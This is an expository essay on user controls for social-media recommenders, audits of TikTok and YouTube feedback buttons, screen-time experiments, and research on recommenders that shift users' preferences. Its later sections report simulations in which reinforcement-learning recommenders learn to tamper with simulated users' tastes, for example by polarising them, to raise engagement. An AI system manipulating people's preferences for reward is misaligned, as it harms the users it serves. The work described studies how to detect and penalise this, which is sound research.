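Mozilla's 2022 study of YouTube, the best-known early test, used data donated by more than 20,000 people. The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented 11%. These figures are four years old and may not reflect how YouTube works now.

*When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent audit, and it covers TikTok. Some users had complained that the app's "Not interested" button did not remember their preferences (Northeastern Global News, 2026). To check, the researchers ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app and trained them on cooking, fitness or sports betting by having them watch more than 200 videos on the topic (Ammon News, *TikTok’s “Not Interested” buttons fails you in merely a few minutes*). Some accounts then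 marked videos on that topic as "Not interested", while others swiped past them. Finally, the accounts stopped giving this negative feedback.

TikTok's "not interested" button at first cut unwanted videos by about 84%, compared with 48% for skipping, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok’s ‘not interested’ feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026), which gives the number of accounts as 90. But Kaplan and colleagues found that once accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Cooking came back especially fast. They also criticise TikTok for making the button hard to find.

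This relapse fits a weighted or temporary signal much better than a fixed rule. A user who pressed the button for a few days and then assumed the effect would last would often be wrong.

The rejected topic might return less strongly for real users, though. The automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* did not take up a new topic to replace the old one, and the paper warns that real people may be less focused on one topic or less persistent in rejecting it. Someone who replaced comedy clips with documentaries would give TikTok something else to recommend, which might keep the clips away for longer. But few people would press the button as diligently as a program does, so the initial improvement might also be smaller.

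Audits of TikTok also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and got substantially different results. Small changes in the test accounts' behavior, such as a slightly different topic, could also change the results. Data that TikTok provided under European privacy law suggested that its recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' explicit actions. This could make a control look weaker than it is for real people, though it is less of a concern for the newer audit, where pressing the button clearly had an effect.

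There seems to be no comparable audit yet of TikTok's topic sliders or Meta's new tools. Even a perfect audit would measure only what users are shown. Automated accounts are good for testing a feed because they watch what they are programmed to watch and have no tastes that could change, so any change must come from the platform. For the same reason, they cannot show what people would come to like.

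### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users reach and change that setting directly. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general duty to offer a full reset.

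The articles also do not specify how long a user's request must stay in effect. If the person who watches the clips chose a feed without profiling, their viewing history would no longer shape what they see, but they would not see documentaries unless they followed accounts that post them.

European guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors go further, recommending that resets be complete and permanent and that users' feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. TikTok would fall short of that standard if the relapse in the audit also happens on teenagers' accounts. The guidelines are voluntary, but the European Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms meet their duties to minors. As of November 2026, the Commission was also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalisation.

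### Why platforms offer these controls

The companies mostly say they offer the controls to give people choice. Search Engine Land reports that Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice-president of product, said people's interests change and Instagram wants to give them control. In the June statement, Mosseri admitted that as recommendations took over the main feed, following an account became a weaker way for people to shape what they saw, and they lost some of their agency. He also said that giving it back is "in our best interest as a business".

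These controls may benefit the platforms too. Likes and viewing time miss some of what people are interested in, and a user who names a missing interest gives the platform information it would otherwise have to infer. PPC Land (2026) reports that when Meta began using in-feed surveys to rank Facebook Reels, it matched videos to people's interests better and retained more users. Users' requests may also help platforms target ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads and content, a change that Meta (2025) announced that October. It is unclear whether a request typed into Your Algorithm counts as such an interaction.

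The platform's interests match the user's when the user already likes what they ask for, but not when the user only wishes they liked it. With the invented scores from the first section, replacing a clip with a documentary lowers predicted engagement by 1.43 points. Replacing ten clips a day would lower it by about 43 points over three days and about 800 over eight weeks. The loss would shrink if the user came to enjoy documentaries, but the platform would have to accept it before knowing whether they would. Requests on Threads avoid most of this loss because they last only three days. Meta may have had another reason for the short duration, since it presents Dear Algo as a tool for fast-moving conversations, where three days makes sense.

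Instagram's tool doesn't let users ask for more posts from accounts they follow, a limit noted in the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026). That request would work against the recommendations that Mosseri credits with keeping people in the feed. Meta offers separate feeds of followed accounts, but users have to switch to them.

### Data that would show a change in preferences

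Instagram and Threads don't say in their announcements whether users came to like the topics they asked for. Figures on how many people use a control, or how long they watch the posts it brings, would not show this.

A platform could run an experiment to test whether these controls move users toward the preferences they say they want. When a user adds a topic, it could ask whether they already enjoy it or would like to. Facebook already asks follow-up questions about posts, so this would be a small addition. Among users who would like to enjoy documentaries and agree to take part, the platform could randomly assign some to have their request honoured for three days and others for eight weeks. The three-day group would be the comparison group.

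Before the experiment, at the end of the eight weeks and again a month later, both groups would see and rate the same few short documentaries. The platform would have to insert these outside the normal ranking. Meta could adapt its Facebook Reels survey, in which randomly chosen viewers rate on a five-point scale how well a video matches their interests. For this experiment, viewers would need to rate how much they enjoyed the video instead.

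If the eight-week group watched more documentaries during the experiment but rated the test films no higher afterwards than the three-day group did, the control would have changed only exposure and behaviour. If the eight-week group's ratings rose more than the three-day group's and were still higher a month later, that would be good evidence of a lasting preference shift. High ratings from the start would point to preference discovery instead.

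## A bedtime reminder that raised late-night viewing, and limits that users set themselves

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing by showing users videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that the recommender learned from people's reactions to these videos and made the feed more engaging. In an American experiment, people who could set daily limits on their own apps cut their use by 16%, and most of that reduction was still there 12 weeks later. Here the users chose the goal rather than the platform, but their limits also blocked the apps, while the reminders were just videos in the feed.

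### One video among four hundred

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips of less than 30 seconds. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform added a fixed bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The bonus stopped for each user after they received one clip, so the platform deliberately changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user gets in a day.

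Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half of them from the group with the bonus. The bonus did not guarantee that a clip would appear, and many people were not on the app at that hour, so only about 18% of the bonus group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Average late-night use across the whole bonus group was still 14.75% higher than in the comparison group, and total time on the app was 2.18% higher. The researchers estimated that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder only because of the bonus.

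Several checks suggest that the experiment worked as designed. The two groups had used the app about equally in the week before. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, treated users were no more likely to receive a reminder and did not use the app more. Both groups also spent the same amount of time on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not choose.

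The effect on late-night use faded from 13.8% in the campaign week (measured weekly, not daily) to 6.9% a week later and 3.6% after eight weeks. The effect on total use was less certain. It stayed at 0.8 to 1.0% for six weeks, only about twice its standard error, and then became too small to detect.

### How a reminder could retrain a feed

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity content. Because it showed them little of it, their ordinary behaviour provided almost no evidence of the error. The campaign showed them a celebrity clip. Many watched it, and the recommender began showing them more celebrity videos and more of what celebrity fans tend to watch. The feed then suited these users better, so they stayed longer, even after the campaign ended.

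Their mathematical model adds that a platform does not change its recommendations after every small piece of evidence, because changes are costly. The recommender combines its old estimate of a user's liking with the new evidence:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × liking suggested by the new evidence

Here ω is the weight given to the new evidence, and it is higher when the user has had more chances to react. The platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold.

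In an invented example, a user's true liking for celebrity videos is 0.6, the recommender's estimate is 0.2, and the feed changes only if the estimate shifts by at least 0.1. Ordinary browsing is weak evidence (ω = 0.1), so the estimate rises by 0.04 and the feed stays the same. The campaign provides stronger evidence (ω = 0.5), so the estimate rises by 0.2 to 0.4 and the feed changes. In the model, a feed's match with a user is 1 minus the squared difference between the user's liking and the share of celebrity videos. If that share follows the estimate, the match improves from 0.84 to 0.96, and the user watches more.

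The user's liking stays at 0.6. The recommender learns the user's tastes here, whereas in the earlier model of music listeners, people discover their own. The content of the message also doesn't matter in this model, so a celebrity telling people to stay up all night would have the same effect as one telling them to go to bed.

### How strong the evidence for learning is

Novelty and persuasion are unlikely to explain the whole result. The novelty of a single 30-second clip should wear off within days, not last eight weeks, and if the clips had persuaded most people, late-night use would have fallen. Among people who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, but this difference could easily be chance.

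The mix of videos in the feed also changed, as one would expect if the recommender had learned something. Categories that celebrity fans already tended to see gained the most, but celebrity entertainment gained surprisingly little. It made up about 2% of the feed, and in the eight weeks after the campaign its share was only 0.58% higher than in the comparison group. Even if the whole increase went to the people who received a reminder because of the bonus, each would have seen about one extra celebrity video every three or four days. The shares of gaming and anime videos rose much more, by 3.9% and 2.5%. If learning caused the extra viewing, it must have done so mostly through these other categories.

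A simpler explanation for this pattern is that people may watch more games and anime late at night. Anyone who stayed up later would then see more of both, and because the researchers measured each category's share of the whole day's feed, this would look like a change in the recommender. The recommender also uses the time of day when ranking videos, so it could show more games and anime late at night without learning anything new about the user.

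Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender's predictions about them would be the least certain. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The researchers also considered whether the clips worked like advertisements, either for celebrity content or for the platform. If the clips had made people fonder of the platform in general, live-stream viewing should have risen too, and it did not. Luo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out an advertising effect.

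Learning from users' reactions to the reminder is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. A platform could test it by showing the reminder to two random groups of users and excluding one group's reactions from the data that train the recommender. If late-night use rose equally in both groups, learning from those reactions would not be the cause.

Either way, this was not user-directed change. The platform wanted to look responsible and to study its own ranking system, and it earns money from the time people spend on the app. Viewers had not said whether they wanted to go to bed earlier, so their behaviour can't be compared with what they wanted. Luo and colleagues did not measure enjoyment or sleep either. If they are right about the mechanism, some viewers got a feed they liked better, others lost sleep they wanted, and many may have experienced both. They suggest that platforms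 could deliberately use similar campaigns to learn what users like, but acknowledge that this would conflict with the original aim of getting people to bed.

### People who limited their own phone use

In the American experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) recruited about 2,000 adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

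A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app. In a survey, they were asked how much time they would ideally spend on each app and encouraged, but not required, to set limits to match. When someone reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Depending on the version, the person could then extend the limit immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Changes to the limit itself took effect the next day.

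About 89% of these participants set a limit low enough to affect their use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. They spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than people without the feature, a reduction of 16%. The effect shrank only slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This suggests they wanted to be restrained, since they could have used their phones less for free.

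In a separate randomisation, the researchers offered a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The payments reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less than the comparison group. The table gives the figures for this and for the sleep reminder.

| | During the intervention | Next three weeks | Three weeks after that |
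|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to use the apps less | 56 fewer minutes a day | 19 fewer minutes | 12 fewer minutes |
| Sleep reminder, late-night use | 13.8% more | 6.4% more | 4.7% more |

Allcott and colleagues interpret the lasting effect of the payments as habit formation, in which using an app more today makes a person want to use it more later. The same process could explain much of the reminder's lasting effect. People who stayed up watching videos for a week may have got used to it, whether or not the recommender had learned anything. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because the mix of content changed, but that argument is weaker if the mix changed because people were watching at a different time of day.

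### The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use

Allcott and colleagues built a model of temptation to estimate how much less people would use their phones if they could decide in advance. In the model, people plan their phone use, but when the time comes, each hour seems more valuable than it did when they planned. The researchers estimated that this temptation adds $1.09 to how much an hour seems to be worth. Without it, the model predicts that people would use the six apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day.

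About half of this figure comes fairly directly from the experiment, in which the limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The other half comes from the model, in which using the apps less today weakens the habit and so reduces use further tomorrow. If that were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank a little. The researchers point out this conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. On the other hand, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, and the true share would be higher if the limits removed only part of it.

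People also varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief that looks back at the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also caution that the participants were volunteers, that the experiment began early in the pandemic, and that short videos have become far more common since. Offering limits without the survey that helped people set them would probably have had a smaller effect.

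### Why other limits have done worse

There seems to be no direct replication of the limits experiment, and studies of other kinds of limits have had less encouraging results. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin. In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a time limit in the app, and used it for two more. Only the 29% who picked the lowest option, 40 minutes a day, benefited from their limits. There was no comparison group because everyone set a limit, but the researchers found much the same in controlled experiments. In those, people had five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and dull paid typing. Setting a limit on the fun activity usually increased the time they spent on it, unless the limit was very low.

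Nesi explains this as budgeting: someone who sets a one-hour limit starts to think of that hour as time they are free to spend. In one experiment, 51% of people believed their limits were reducing their use, and only 8% correctly said the limits were increasing it. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) also reports that reminders and daily limits may lead some TikTok users to spend more time online.

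Limits that someone else chooses can also fail because people don't keep to them. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes studies in which researchers told young adults to cut their social media use from nearly three hours a day to 30 minutes. Only 10% managed it for even one week. In another study, with a 60-minute limit and daily reminders, more than half missed the target on all 21 days.

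Phone Dashboard's limits differed from these in several ways that probably helped. People based their limits on how much they wanted to use each app, and most set them well below their current use. Without extensions, the limits would have cut use by an average of 53 minutes a day. Each app also closed when it reached its limit, and most people could not reopen it immediately. No study has yet shown which of these differences matters most. Allcott and colleagues are analysing the effect of the different waiting times, which would at least show how much of the benefit depends on making limits hard to override.

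### Habitual and goal-directed control

A person can sincerely decide at dinner to stop watching at midnight and still be watching an hour later. Psychologists often explain this by distinguishing two ways of choosing. Under goal-directed control, people consider an action's consequences, such as being tired at work the next day. Habitual control means repeating what has been rewarding in the past, without considering what will follow.

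Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who do both. Each simulated user gives every possible action two values and combines them:

value of an action = β × goal-directed value + (1 − β) × habitual value

In an invented example, a user at midnight is choosing between watching another clip and stopping. Out of habit, the user values the clip at 0.8 and stopping at 0.2. Thinking ahead, the user would value the clip at 0.3 and stopping at 0.9. If β, the weight on thinking ahead, is 0.3, the clip is worth 0.65 overall and stopping 0.41, so the user keeps watching. If β is 0.7, the clip is worth 0.45 and stopping 0.69, so the user stops. The user's goals are the same in both cases, but they have more influence when β is higher. If β falls when people are tired, a plan made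 at dinner will be hardest to keep at bedtime.

Livella and colleagues then compared recommenders. One optimized only for engagement, and most simulated users for whom the content was highly addictive developed a pattern the researchers classify as addicted, repeatedly choosing short-term rewards over better long-term options. The alternative had two parts. One part earned a point when the user accepted a recommendation and lost a point when the user rejected it. The other earned a point when the user stayed away and lost a point when a session went on too long.

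At first this design reduced addicted behaviour, but over time many users left the platform. It worked better when the part that optimised for engagement learned more slowly, and better still when both parts learned from every interaction. The final version substantially reduced addicted behaviour without reducing engagement.

As in the earlier simulation of users with meta-preferences, the result depends on the researchers' assumptions, here about which states were healthy, how likely a short session was to become a long one, and what harm followed. Unlike the users in that simulation, the users here could not say what they wanted, and someone else decided when they had watched enough, as with the sleep reminder.

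### Stopping earlier is different from enjoying it less

Someone who stops watching at midnight may enjoy the clips as much as ever, and may not want to enjoy them less, because their goal is to sleep. They need help acting on a preference they already have. A time limit would do little for someone who wants to develop a new preference, such as a liking for documentaries, unless they happened to fill the free time with documentaries.

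The limits in the American experiment seem mainly to have restrained people's use of the six apps. About half of the time they saved on those apps went to other apps on the same phone, which suggests they still wanted something to look at. They could use the limits until the study ended, so it is unclear whether they would have gone back to their old habits without them.

The payments are a better test of lasting change because they ended, and part of the reduction remained afterward. Recipients also did not switch to other apps, at least while the payments lasted. But this does not show that they enjoyed social media less. Allcott and colleagues list several possible causes of the lasting effect, including weaker links with friends on the apps and fewer cues that trigger automatic checking. Someone can stop automatically opening Instagram in bed and still enjoy it as much when they do open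 it.

The interventions brought people closer to what they wanted. The researchers asked participants how much they would ideally have cut their recent phone use. Compared with the comparison group, the ideal cut was about 5 percentage points smaller in the group with limits and about 9 points smaller in the group with payments. Almost nobody wanted to use their phone more, so these figures are close to the measure of benefit defined at the start, applied to behaviour instead of liking.

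Having people rate the same few clips before and after would show whether their enjoyment had changed as well. It would also help to ask how strong their urge to keep watching was, because people can strongly want another clip and then not enjoy it much.

### A midnight limit that clicks cannot undo

A user might tell a recommender, "Help me stop at midnight." The simplest approach would be to treat the request as one more item to rank, such as a screen that suggests stopping for the night. Suppose that screen scores 3 and the next comedy clip scores 2.56, as in the example in the first section. The screen ranks first on the first night, but the user sometimes ignores it, and each clip watched after midnight raises the predicted score of similar clips by 0.1. After five clips, the next one scores 3.06, so the screen no longer appears and the recommender has stopped acting on the user's request.

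To prevent this, the recommender would have to store the user's request separately from its engagement predictions. After midnight, it would stop recommending videos, however high they scored. The request would then work as a fixed rule, like the feed settings discussed earlier, rather than as one signal among many.

The recommender would also have to learn differently from late viewing. Normally, if a user watches clips until 1 a.m., the system learns which clips keep that user awake and can show more of them at 11:50 the next night. It could instead leave viewing after midnight out of its training data. It would lose little information about the user's tastes, because it could still learn from what they watch earlier in the evening. It should also leave out views of the reminder, so that watching a celebrity's bedtime message to the end doesn't lead it to recommend more celebrity clips.

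Someone who starts working night shifts may no longer want the limit. One way to tell such a change of mind from a lapse, based on Phone Dashboard, is to let the user change the rule at any time but apply the change the next day, when the temptation to see one more clip has passed. For an exception that night, the user could wait a few minutes and then continue. Allcott and colleagues argue that even a short delay can help if temptation fades quickly, while people might abandon a limit that allows no exceptions.

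The recommender would also need an incentive to let the user leave. It could receive a reward when the user leaves, as in the simulation by Livella and colleagues, but only after the hour the user chose. If it received the reward at any time of day, it might learn to make the whole feed dull, even at eight for a user who only wants to stop at midnight. As the deadline approaches, it could also avoid videos likely to keep the user watching past it, such as a 20-minute video at 11:50 or the first part of a series that ends on a cliffhanger.

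Even if all of this worked, the user could open another app after midnight. The phone's operating system could better prevent that because it can apply one bedtime to every app. A platform testing its own midnight limit would therefore need to measure total phone use and sleep, as well as time on its own app, for several weeks. If the Chinese experiment had measured only whether people received the bedtime message, the campaign would have counted as a success.

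## A method for predicting and penalising preference shifts

The bedtime campaign may have retrained the feed by accident, but a recommender trained to maximise engagement over weeks or months could learn to change users' tastes because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting such changes before a platform deploys a new recommender, and training the recommender to avoid them. In their simulation, this kept users much closer to their original tastes, though engagement fell by about 30%. The method cannot support user-directed change on its own, because it does not distinguish a shift the user asked for from one the user would hate.

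### Why changing a user's taste can pay

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward over time. Here the reward is engagement. Suppose a user likes comedy, cooking and sport, and a varied feed earns 10 minutes of viewing a day in both the first and second months. Prank videos earn only 7 minutes a day in the first month, because the user is lukewarm about them, but 16 in the second, because the user has grown fond of them. Adding the two months' figures, the pranks earn more reward than the varied feed, 23 compared with 20.

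A recommender that counts only the current month chooses the varied feed, while one that counts both months equally chooses the pranks. Most systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Such a recommender chooses the pranks if 7 + 16γ is more than 10 + 10γ, which happens when γ is above 0.5. Carroll and colleagues used 0.99 for their long-term recommender. An incentive to change the user's taste means here only that doing so earns the recommender a higher score.

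Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a general version of this for a simple case, in which a system can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch, because the later gains will outweigh any initial loss of reward.

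*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives an early demonstration. Its program recommended 30 political posts in a row to a simulated user, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing posts from the opposing side made left- and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

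The program learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, before switching to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring the strong-left user to the limit, the program would lose 2.4 expected clicks while showing them and gain 5.25 over the last 15 posts. It did not do this with centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change.

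Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule into the simulation, so their result shows that a recommender can find and use such an effect, not that real users respond this way. A crude alternative did about as well. It recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the program kept learning to tamper when it could have done about as well without tampering. The alternative's performance also suggests that a platform might lose little by avoiding tampering.

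### Predicting the shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues' method starts from records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose. It uses the following symbols, slightly simplified.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The policy, or rule, by which a recommender turns a user's history into the next list of items |
| sₜ | The list shown at step t |
| xₜ | The item the user chooses from that list |
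| uₜ | The user's preferences at step t under the policy being tested |
| bₜ | Baseline preferences, which the designer treats as an acceptable result at step t |

A user's preferences, uₜ, and an item, xₜ, are both lists of numbers. The item's value to the user is uₜ · xₜ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If someone's preferences are 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for documentaries, a pure comedy clip (1, 0) is worth 0.8 to them and a pure documentary (0, 1) is worth 0.6.

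Nobody can observe uₜ directly, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. Because choices alone do not reveal preferences, they also assume that people usually, but not always, pick the items they value most. They use this assumption to turn the estimate into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next list, and adjust the network until its predictions match the real choices.

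The designer tests a new policy by running it on the learned model. The policy produces a list, the model simulates a choice, and that choice is added to the history the policy uses to produce the next list. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of users' preferences under the new policy before any real person uses it. The forecast's accuracy depends on the past data, which need to include varied recommendations because a new policy may lead users to preferences that the old one never did.

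The designer then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is how those preferences would have changed under random recommendations. Ideally, they would know how a person would develop with full knowledge of everything on offer, and they use a random feed as a practical substitute. The substitute is rough, because a month of random videos could also change someone's tastes, and few people would regard the result as their natural development.

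The distance from a baseline is the extra value that the chosen items have to the changed user:

distance = sum over all steps of (uₜ · xₜ − bₜ · xₜ)

Suppose the recommender turns the user above into a pure comedy fan, with preferences of (1, 0). A comedy clip is now worth 1 to them but would have been worth 0.8 to their earlier self, so that step adds 0.2 to the distance. The training score is engagement minus a weight ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and a weight ν₂ times the distance from natural shifts. Writing nₜ for the naturally shifted preferences, the score at each step works out as:

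(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(uₜ · xₜ) + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(nₜ · xₜ)

The penalty is therefore equivalent to judging every item by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave all three equal weight.

### What happened to the simulated users

In the simulation, tastes and items were points on a circle. Users' tastes started around 130° and gradually moved toward preferences that they expected the feed to serve well. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices especially predictable near 80° and 270°, and most of all at 270°, so a recommender could do best by moving their tastes there.

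They compared a short-term recommender, which maximised only the next reward, with a long-term one, each with and without the penalty. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose, judged from each of the three points of view.

| Judged by | Short-term | Long-term | Short-term, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
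| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preference shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender produced the highest engagement and moved users' preferences far from where they began, although a random feed would have moved most of them the other way. Judged by users' original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company would find hard to accept. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum.

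These figures come from recommenders trained and judged with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked, whereas a platform would have only the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommender on that model instead, the penalty still worked, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two versions correctly, but it scored the unpenalised one at 7.17 and so underestimated its harm. That is a serious weakness in a method meant to warn platforms about harmful recommenders, especially since real people are more complicated than the simulated users, who were represented as points on a circle.

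### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to train the recommender so that changing users' tastes doesn't increase its reward. The simplest way is to shorten its horizon, the period over which it adds up rewards. If only the first month counts, the pranks earn a reward of 7 and the varied feed earns 10, so the recommender leaves the user's taste alone.

A recommender with a short horizon cannot take later effects into account. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement today but later erodes trust in the recommendations. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The incentive to shift preferences can also return through the way engineers select systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that changes to a training set-up can bring out incentives that previously had no effect. For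 example, a platform might train its recommenders on immediate clicks but keep whichever version has the highest engagement after three months. That could favour versions that happen to make users easier to please.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but change the objective. A recommendation can raise future engagement by building a user's loyalty to the service or by changing what the user likes, and a path-specific objective credits only the first. To calculate it, the designer replaces the user's later tastes with the tastes they would have had under some default, such as random recommendations or no change at all. In the example, the user would then still be lukewarm about pranks in the second month, so the pranks would score 7 + 7 = 14 against 20 for the varied feed.

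Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the shorter path. An ordinary program pushes the person into a river and collects a reward of 10, while the path-specific one takes the longer path for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific program uses the shorter path. Similarly, a recommender trained this way could respond if a friend got the user interested in pranks, but it would gain nothing by creating the interest itself.

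### How tastes can shift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

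A recommender can change a user's taste just by serving it accurately. If a user's taste is 20% documentaries and 80% clips, a recommender that always shows the item they are most likely to watch will show only clips. If their taste moves a tenth of the way toward the feed at each step, as in the earlier drift example, the documentary share falls from 20% to 7% in ten steps. The recommender optimises only for the next choice and gains nothing from this change, but the user now wants documentaries less.

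Researchers have reproduced this effect with language models simulating users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such agents saw only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher. The higher ratings may reflect how language models respond to what they are shown more than how people's tastes change.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if ordinary recommendations are unlikely to change preferences for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They suggest that political preferences may meet it, since people already encounter many different influences, but they concede that stability is hard to prove. A taste for short videos seems less likely to meet the condition, since someone may form it largely within one app.

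### The same penalty for a wanted and an unwanted shift

Ashton and Franklin object that these methods ignore whether the user wants the shift. Some people are glad that a recommender changed their taste, and causal analysis cannot identify them. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender that keeps someone from developing a preference they want may trap them in one they don't want, which is also a harm.

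Suppose a user's liking for documentaries would stay at 0.3 under the baseline, and their target is 0.6. A recommender could lower it to 0.1, leave it at 0.3 or raise it to 0.5. The next table adds invented engagement scores and a penalty of 10 points per unit of distance from the baseline. The last column uses the measure of benefit defined at the start, with the baseline as the comparison condition.

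| Result | Engagement | Score after penalty | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to 0.1 | 10 | 8 | −0.2 |
| Stays at 0.3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Moves to 0.5 | 8 | 6 | +0.2 |

Both shifts lose 2 points, although one moves the user toward the target and the other moves them away from it. With this penalty, the recommender leaves the user at 0.3, but with a penalty of only 2 points per unit, it would move them to 0.1, for a score of 9.6. No penalty of this kind would make it choose 0.5.

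The measure that Carroll and colleagues use also gives the same penalty for shifts of equal size in either direction. If the baseline taste is at 130° and the recommender moves the user 30° either way, items that perfectly match the new taste are worth 1 to the changed user and 0.87 to the baseline user, so the penalty is 0.13 per step.

Carroll and colleagues would accept some of this criticism. They present their baselines as a cautious way to flag changes for further investigation, and acknowledge that the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless ones. The objection applies less to path-specific objectives, because a recommender trained on them does not resist changes that users make independently. It could still show more documentaries to someone who searches for them every evening, but it would get no reward for helping that person come to like them.

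### Replacing the baseline with the user's target

An obvious remedy is to penalise distance from the user's target instead. In the example, with a target of 0.6 and the same penalty of 10 points per unit, moving to 0.1 would score 5, staying at 0.3 would score 6, and moving to 0.5 would score 7. The recommender would choose the move to 0.5, which is the shift the user wants.

Replacing the baseline with the target in the formula would reward items that a person with the target taste would value. The recommender could then earn a high score by showing documentaries every day to someone who never came to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with judging everything by a single "privileged" set of preferences. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, by pushing him into a poet's life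 and keeping him there even though he turns out to hate it. The penalty should therefore depend on how far the user's actual tastes are from the target.

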